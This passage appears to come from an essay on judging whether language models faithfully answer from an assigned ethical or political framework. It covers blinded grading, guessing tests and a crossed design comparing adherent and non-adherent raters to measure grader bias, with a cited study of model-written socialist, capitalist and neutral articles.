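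The same experiment suggests that recognising a slant is different from preferring a text. Kennedy and colleagues gave models three articles on an economic headline, written from socialist, capitalist and neutral perspectives. The models identified the neutral article between 68% and 85% of the time, but chose it only 27% to 40% of the time when asked which article they preferred. A faithfulness judge might likewise know which answer is more utilitarian but choose the other if the question is loosely worded.

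### Guessing the standpoint

In another form of blinding, the developer withholds the assigned framework and asks the grader to guess it from the answer. If the instruction was to answer as a Kantian and she says "Kantian", the developer counts the answer as a success. The grader never has to approve of the answer or compare it with her own view, so this method appears to avoid leakage.

Kennedy and colleagues used such a test to check the articles on economic headlines. Ten annotators, all postgraduate researchers in computer science or related fields, labelled 500 articles as socialist, neutral or capitalist without knowing what the models had been asked to write. Kennedy's team replaced giveaway words such as "socialism" with "BLANK". Overall, 75% of the labels matched the instructions, ranging from 63% for Google's Gemma to 87% for Phi-4.

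The 75% figure is less impressive than it looks because annotators read three articles on the same headline and had to use each label exactly once. An annotator who guessed at random would average a third correct. One who could always spot the neutral article, and guessed which of the others was socialist, would average two-thirds. The result is well above chance, but it doesn't show that annotators could reliably recognise each ideology on its own.

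A more serious problem is how the guidelines defined success. They linked socialist writing to collective welfare, social justice and criticism of the system, and capitalist writing to market logic, investors and growth. Annotators were encouraged to skim for strong cues and to read in full only if the framing was unclear. For the headline "How to Focus in a Manic Market", one model's socialist article blamed market swings on a system that puts profit first, and its capitalist article presented them as a welcome opportunity. Both articles fit the guidelines. A socialist article defending markets among worker-owned firms might represent a real socialist tradition more accurately than the first article did, but annotators could easily label it neutral or capitalist.

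Training on such guesses would reward stereotypes and jargon. An answer that repeats "maximise total welfare" in every paragraph is easy to identify as utilitarian, even if its arithmetic is wrong. It is harder to recognise the theory in an answer that calls the surgeon's operation right but says doctors should never be trained to consider it, though that answer is entirely faithful to act utilitarianism. Masking the theory's name removes only the most obvious clue. A developer would also have to mask "duty", "dignity" and "maxim" in the Kantian answers, which would leave little of the argument readable.

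Guessing tests are more useful for finding failures. If knowledgeable readers can't tell an answer written for a Kantian from one written with no framework assigned, the model has probably ignored the instruction. The test is harder when the options are similar. To tell an act utilitarian answer from a rule utilitarian one, a reader has to follow the argument, because the word "welfare" could appear in either.

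### Comparing adherents with non-adherents

After hiding whatever she can from the graders, a developer needs to know how much their own standpoint affects the scores. She can measure this with a crossed design, which gives the same blinded pairs of answers to compare to both graders who hold the framework and graders who don't.

Suppose the prompt asks for an act utilitarian's answer. Each pair contains one sympathetic answer, which finds a reason not to kill, and one that accepts the killing. The developer removes the writers' names, has the same editor reword both answers, shuffles their order and gives every rater the same written principles. She also tests all the raters' knowledge of the theory and recruits groups with similar results. Without this matching, a difference between the groups' ratings could just mean that the outsiders don't know what act utilitarianism is.

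Suppose non-adherents prefer the sympathetic answer 60% of the time and adherents prefer it 45% of the time. Both groups read the same texts, so the gap of 15 percentage points comes from differences between the raters, not from the answers' quality. Those differences include the raters' standpoint and anything else the developer failed to match, such as age or religion.

The difference between the groups' votes doesn't show which group is right, because several combinations of faithfulness and leakage produce exactly these votes. On the reward scale used for the wounded combatant, a 60% preference for the sympathetic answer corresponds to a gap of 0.41 in its favour, and a 45% preference to a gap of 0.20 against it.

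| Assumption | More faithful answer | Leakage among non-adherents | Leakage among adherents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherents are unbiased | Less sympathetic, by 0.20 | 0.61 towards the sympathetic answer | None |
| Non-adherents are unbiased | Sympathetic, by 0.41 | None | 0.61 towards the less sympathetic answer |
| Both are equally biased, in opposite directions | Sympathetic, by 0.10 | 0.30 towards the sympathetic answer | 0.30 towards the less sympathetic answer |

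Adherents know their own view, but they can also be biased, for instance by pride in accepting hard conclusions, so the second row is possible as well as the first. Both groups could also lean the same way by different amounts. If both lean towards the sympathetic answer, the other answer is more faithful by more than the 0.20 that the adherents' votes suggest.

More raters make the estimate of the gap more precise, but they can't show which explanation is right. With 100 independent choices in each group, the margin of error on the 15-point gap is about 14 points, and with 1,000 it is about 4 points. Twenty people who make 50 choices each provide less information than 1,000 people who make one each, because a rater's choices tend to resemble one another.

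The same design can show whether blinding works. The developer gives half of each group the usual form, which includes the theory's name and the word "better", and gives the other half the blinded version. If the gap between adherents and non-adherents is 25 points on the usual form and 15 on the blinded one, blinding has reduced it by 10 points. A smaller gap could also mean that the blinded form is so confusing that everyone guesses, which would push both groups towards 50%. To rule this out, the developer can include pairs in which one answer is plainly unfaithful and check that raters still reject it.

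To learn which group is biased, she needs pairs of answers with a known correct choice. She can make some by taking two equally faithful answers and planting an error in one, such as an appeal to a consequence that the prompt has ruled out. If she plants comparable errors in sympathetic and unsympathetic answers, a fair rater should catch both equally often. Suppose adherents reject the flawed answer 80% of the time whether it recommends killing or mercy, while non-adherents reject it 80% of the time when it recommends killing but only 60% when it recommends mercy. That would be direct evidence of leakage among the non-adherents and would make the first row of the table the most plausible.
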